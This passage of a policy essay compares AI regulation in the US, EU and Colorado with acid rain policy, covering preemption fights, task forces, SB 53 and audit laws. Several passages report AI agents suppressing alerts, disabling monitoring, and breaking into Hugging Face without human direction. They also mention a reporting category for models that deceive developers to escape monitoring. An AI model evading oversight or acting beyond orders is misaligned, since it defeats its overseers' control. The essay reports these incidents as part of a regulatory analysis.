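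President Donald Trump also acted on his own authority. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules could override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these steps was a statute and reports EPIC's argument that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws.

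A moratorium on state AI laws would have done more to prevent early action than the 1980 acid rain Act, which did not change existing powers. Such a ban would remove the interim measures that make it reasonable to wait for federal research.

But supporters of the ban argued more about cost, competition with China and who should regulate than about unfinished science. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, complained of fifty different regimes that "threaten to stifle innovation", according to Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Research on AI risks would not resolve this dispute.

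Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had chaired the House task force, took eighteen months after its report to draft a broad federal law with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would require large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. A federal center for AI standards would oversee the auditing with $300 million over three years.

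On the six tests, the draft would have done well on interim measures and data. In return, it would have barred states from regulating how companies build AI systems. Both the audits and the ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. That would have given Congress a deadline for its next decision, but if it had failed to agree by then, the federal audits would have stopped just when three years of results were available.

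A narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July 2026. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law stricter than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. Democrats had just won both chambers, and some members were discussing a special House panel or a joint committee on AI. Until another panel has a mandate, nobody can tell whether it would speed up a law by getting around disputes between committees or give members a reason to wait for its report.

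There is little evidence that the forums or the task force were intended to delay regulation. Senators may have used the unfinished work as a reason to wait in 2023 and 2024, but establishing this would require speeches or votes in which they cited it. It is doubtful that the work actually delayed a general law. Congress was no more able to agree on one in the two years after both groups had finished, which suggests that their unfinished work was not the main obstacle.

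### Colorado's task force and Europe's missing standards

Colorado passed its AI law first and studied it afterward. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed an act requiring developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. He asked for changes before the law was due to take effect in February 2026, and a state task force spent the following months considering what to change.

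The task force reported in February 2025. It sorted the proposed changes by how close the members were to agreement, and on several they firmly disagreed. It mainly considered how to word the law rather than how often AI systems discriminate. That summer the Legislature moved the start date to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the federal Justice Department went to court over the law, but Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had wanted to keep the original, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

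The original duties therefore never took effect. The task force may have contributed by giving opponents a list of provisions to contest, but the companies' objections and the lawsuits are at least as good an explanation. If anything, the law's start date protected it better than a study mandate would have, because opponents had to win a vote to postpone that date.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also set a start date, August 2026, for most duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing. Companies were supposed to have technical standards by then for testing a system or documenting its data. The European Commission had asked the standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the duties to the availability of standards, with final dates of December 2027 or August 2028, depending on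 the kind of system. The EU adopted a postponement in 2026.

The missing standards were a real reason for this. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law. Without one, it has to work out its own method and hope regulators accept it, which could be expensive for a small company. But the Act did not make the duties depend on the standards, and it let the Commission write substitute specifications if the standards bodies failed to produce them.

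The timing of the postponement also depended on more than the standards. In July 2025, after the standards bodies had missed their deadline, dozens of large European companies asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission said there would be none. Four months later it proposed the postponement as part of a package to make European business more competitive. The case for delay probably depended on the unfinished technical work, and pressure to lower costs made governments more willing to accept a delay.

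The EU is the clearest example here of delay by effect, because the start date moved and the lack of standards was a stated reason. Whether it also counts as delay by use depends partly on how the term is defined, since the standards concern how to comply and not whether AI is harmful. There is no good evidence that anyone commissioned the standards to postpone the law. The Commission's proposal included final dates, which the acid rain program never had. Britain's deferred AI bill fits the comparison less well, because the government had not tied it to the results of a particular study. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models and had not introduced a bill a year later.

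### Laws that produce evidence while they apply

Some governments have adopted rules that make companies produce information without waiting for a study to finish.

| Law | What it produces | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety plans, risk summaries and incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Technical documents and, for the most capable models, risk evaluations | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
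| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans and incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Safety audits by outside firms | Enacted in 2026 |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Criteria and a registry for auditors | Enacted; criteria due by 1 May 2027, main work on the registry by 1 December 2027 |

Illinois's law was the first in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California's two laws on auditors do not require any company to hire one. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described SB 813 as writing a main recommendation of the governor's expert group into law. The state is scheduled to publish its criteria for auditors almost two years after that recommendation.

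The Commission has the strongest powers to obtain data. It can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and fine a company that refuses. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems but not these duties on model developers, so the rules that produce evidence about the largest models came into force before many of the rules on how businesses use AI.

The first year of SB 53 showed how a definition can limit the evidence a law produces. Developers have fifteen days to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers loss of control or theft of a model that leaves someone hurt or killed, and any harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. CalMatters reported that advocates wanted a lower threshold to cover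 more incidents like the 2026 hackings.

CalMatters leaves out one of the law's reporting categories. A company must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This category might have covered a discovery that OpenAI reported in October 2026. According to the state, AI agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). But a company that thinks the added risk is small can decide that it has nothing to report.

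The law's review process may not correct this. From 2027 the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but this requirement does not include the definition of an incident. The state will also publish a yearly summary of incidents without naming the companies.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used a subpoena to investigate the Hugging Face attack. His office said that OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions" and that the known attacks might be "just the tip of the iceberg", according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November under older laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices. OpenAI replied that it had published technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively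 with his office. No court has ruled on the dispute yet, but Bonta had to rely on an investigation for information that a broader reporting rule would have required OpenAI to give the state routinely.

The second California study proposed shortening the reporting deadline to 48 hours, covering more incidents, and making auditors more independent. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The study suggested that the state might assign auditors to companies and should be able to revoke the license of an auditor who was not independent enough.

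### How AI differs from acid rain

Outside scientists could collect rain and sample lakes without a power company's permission. AI developers, by contrast, control access to their unreleased models, their test records and much of the information about failures. That control is a reason to start with disclosure and audits rather than wait for outside research, and to be cautious about detailed technical rules.

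NAPAP also lacked measured emissions from power plants, so the difference is smaller than it looks. SB 53 requires AI companies to disclose information but lets them black out trade secrets and security details, and it exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The state may therefore learn more without independent researchers learning much.

AI findings also go out of date faster than acid rain findings did. A coal plant could run for forty years, so a measurement made in 1984 was still useful in 1990. California's expert group published its report in June 2025, when most experts agreed that AI models could not carry out long projects, such as several days of programming, on their own. Thirteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without human direction.

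In the worked example of the ten-year study, controls had an expected benefit of 0.8 a year without research and 2 a year with it. Delaying controls for a nine-month study would forfeit only 0.6 of benefit. If the study's answer stayed valid for just two years, knowing it would add 2.4 (1.2 a year). Since each year of delay forfeits 0.8, waiting more than three years would lose more benefit than the answer would add. These numbers are also invented, but they illustrate why rapid change can justify a short study and undermine the case for a long one.

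Rapid change is also a reason to avoid rules that are hard to revise. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year ban on state laws because "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The same objection applies to a technical requirement that nobody can update for three years. Regular reviews would help if they cover the parts of the law most likely to go wrong.

Acid rain had already done visible harm by 1980, but many of the feared harms from AI, such as its use in a biological attack that kills thousands, are still forecasts. This strengthens the argument against expensive, permanent restrictions, but it does not support waiting until the harm happens, since such a disaster could not be undone. SB 53's definition of an incident comes too close to requiring that wait.

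After the incidents observed in 2026, it is no longer reasonable to describe loss of control as purely hypothetical. Bonta counted the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That count is an allegation in a lawsuit, and it doesn't show how serious the other incidents were. But OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot" and accepted that capable agents could get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody had ordered. The attack provides little evidence of how likely such a system is to kill people, so it supports rules on testing and containment more directly than a general halt to AI development.

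Regulators could also measure acid rain pollution in tons of sulfur dioxide, but AI harm has no equivalent unit. Computing power is a poor measure of harm, and counting incidents gives a minor breach the same weight as a major one. The lack of a good unit makes it harder to design a cap or to tell whether a rule has worked, which is an argument for modest rules at first. It also makes an open-ended study more dangerous, because nobody can say when researchers have measured enough.

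Without such a unit, the side that can express its losses in dollars has an advantage. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as the economy grew faster. The figure depends on the group's assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. Opponents of an override have no comparable figure for the harm that state laws might prevent, an imbalance also present in NAPAP's interim assessment.

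Coal states led the resistance to acid rain controls, but California passed one of the first AI safety laws even though it has the most to lose from driving AI companies away. It attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90 percent of all venture capital in the country, and the money helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus. Its residents share the risks of AI as well as the profits, and at least one major developer supported the law. Both factors make state action easier than it was for acid rain, though the companies can still seek a weaker national law that overrides state laws.
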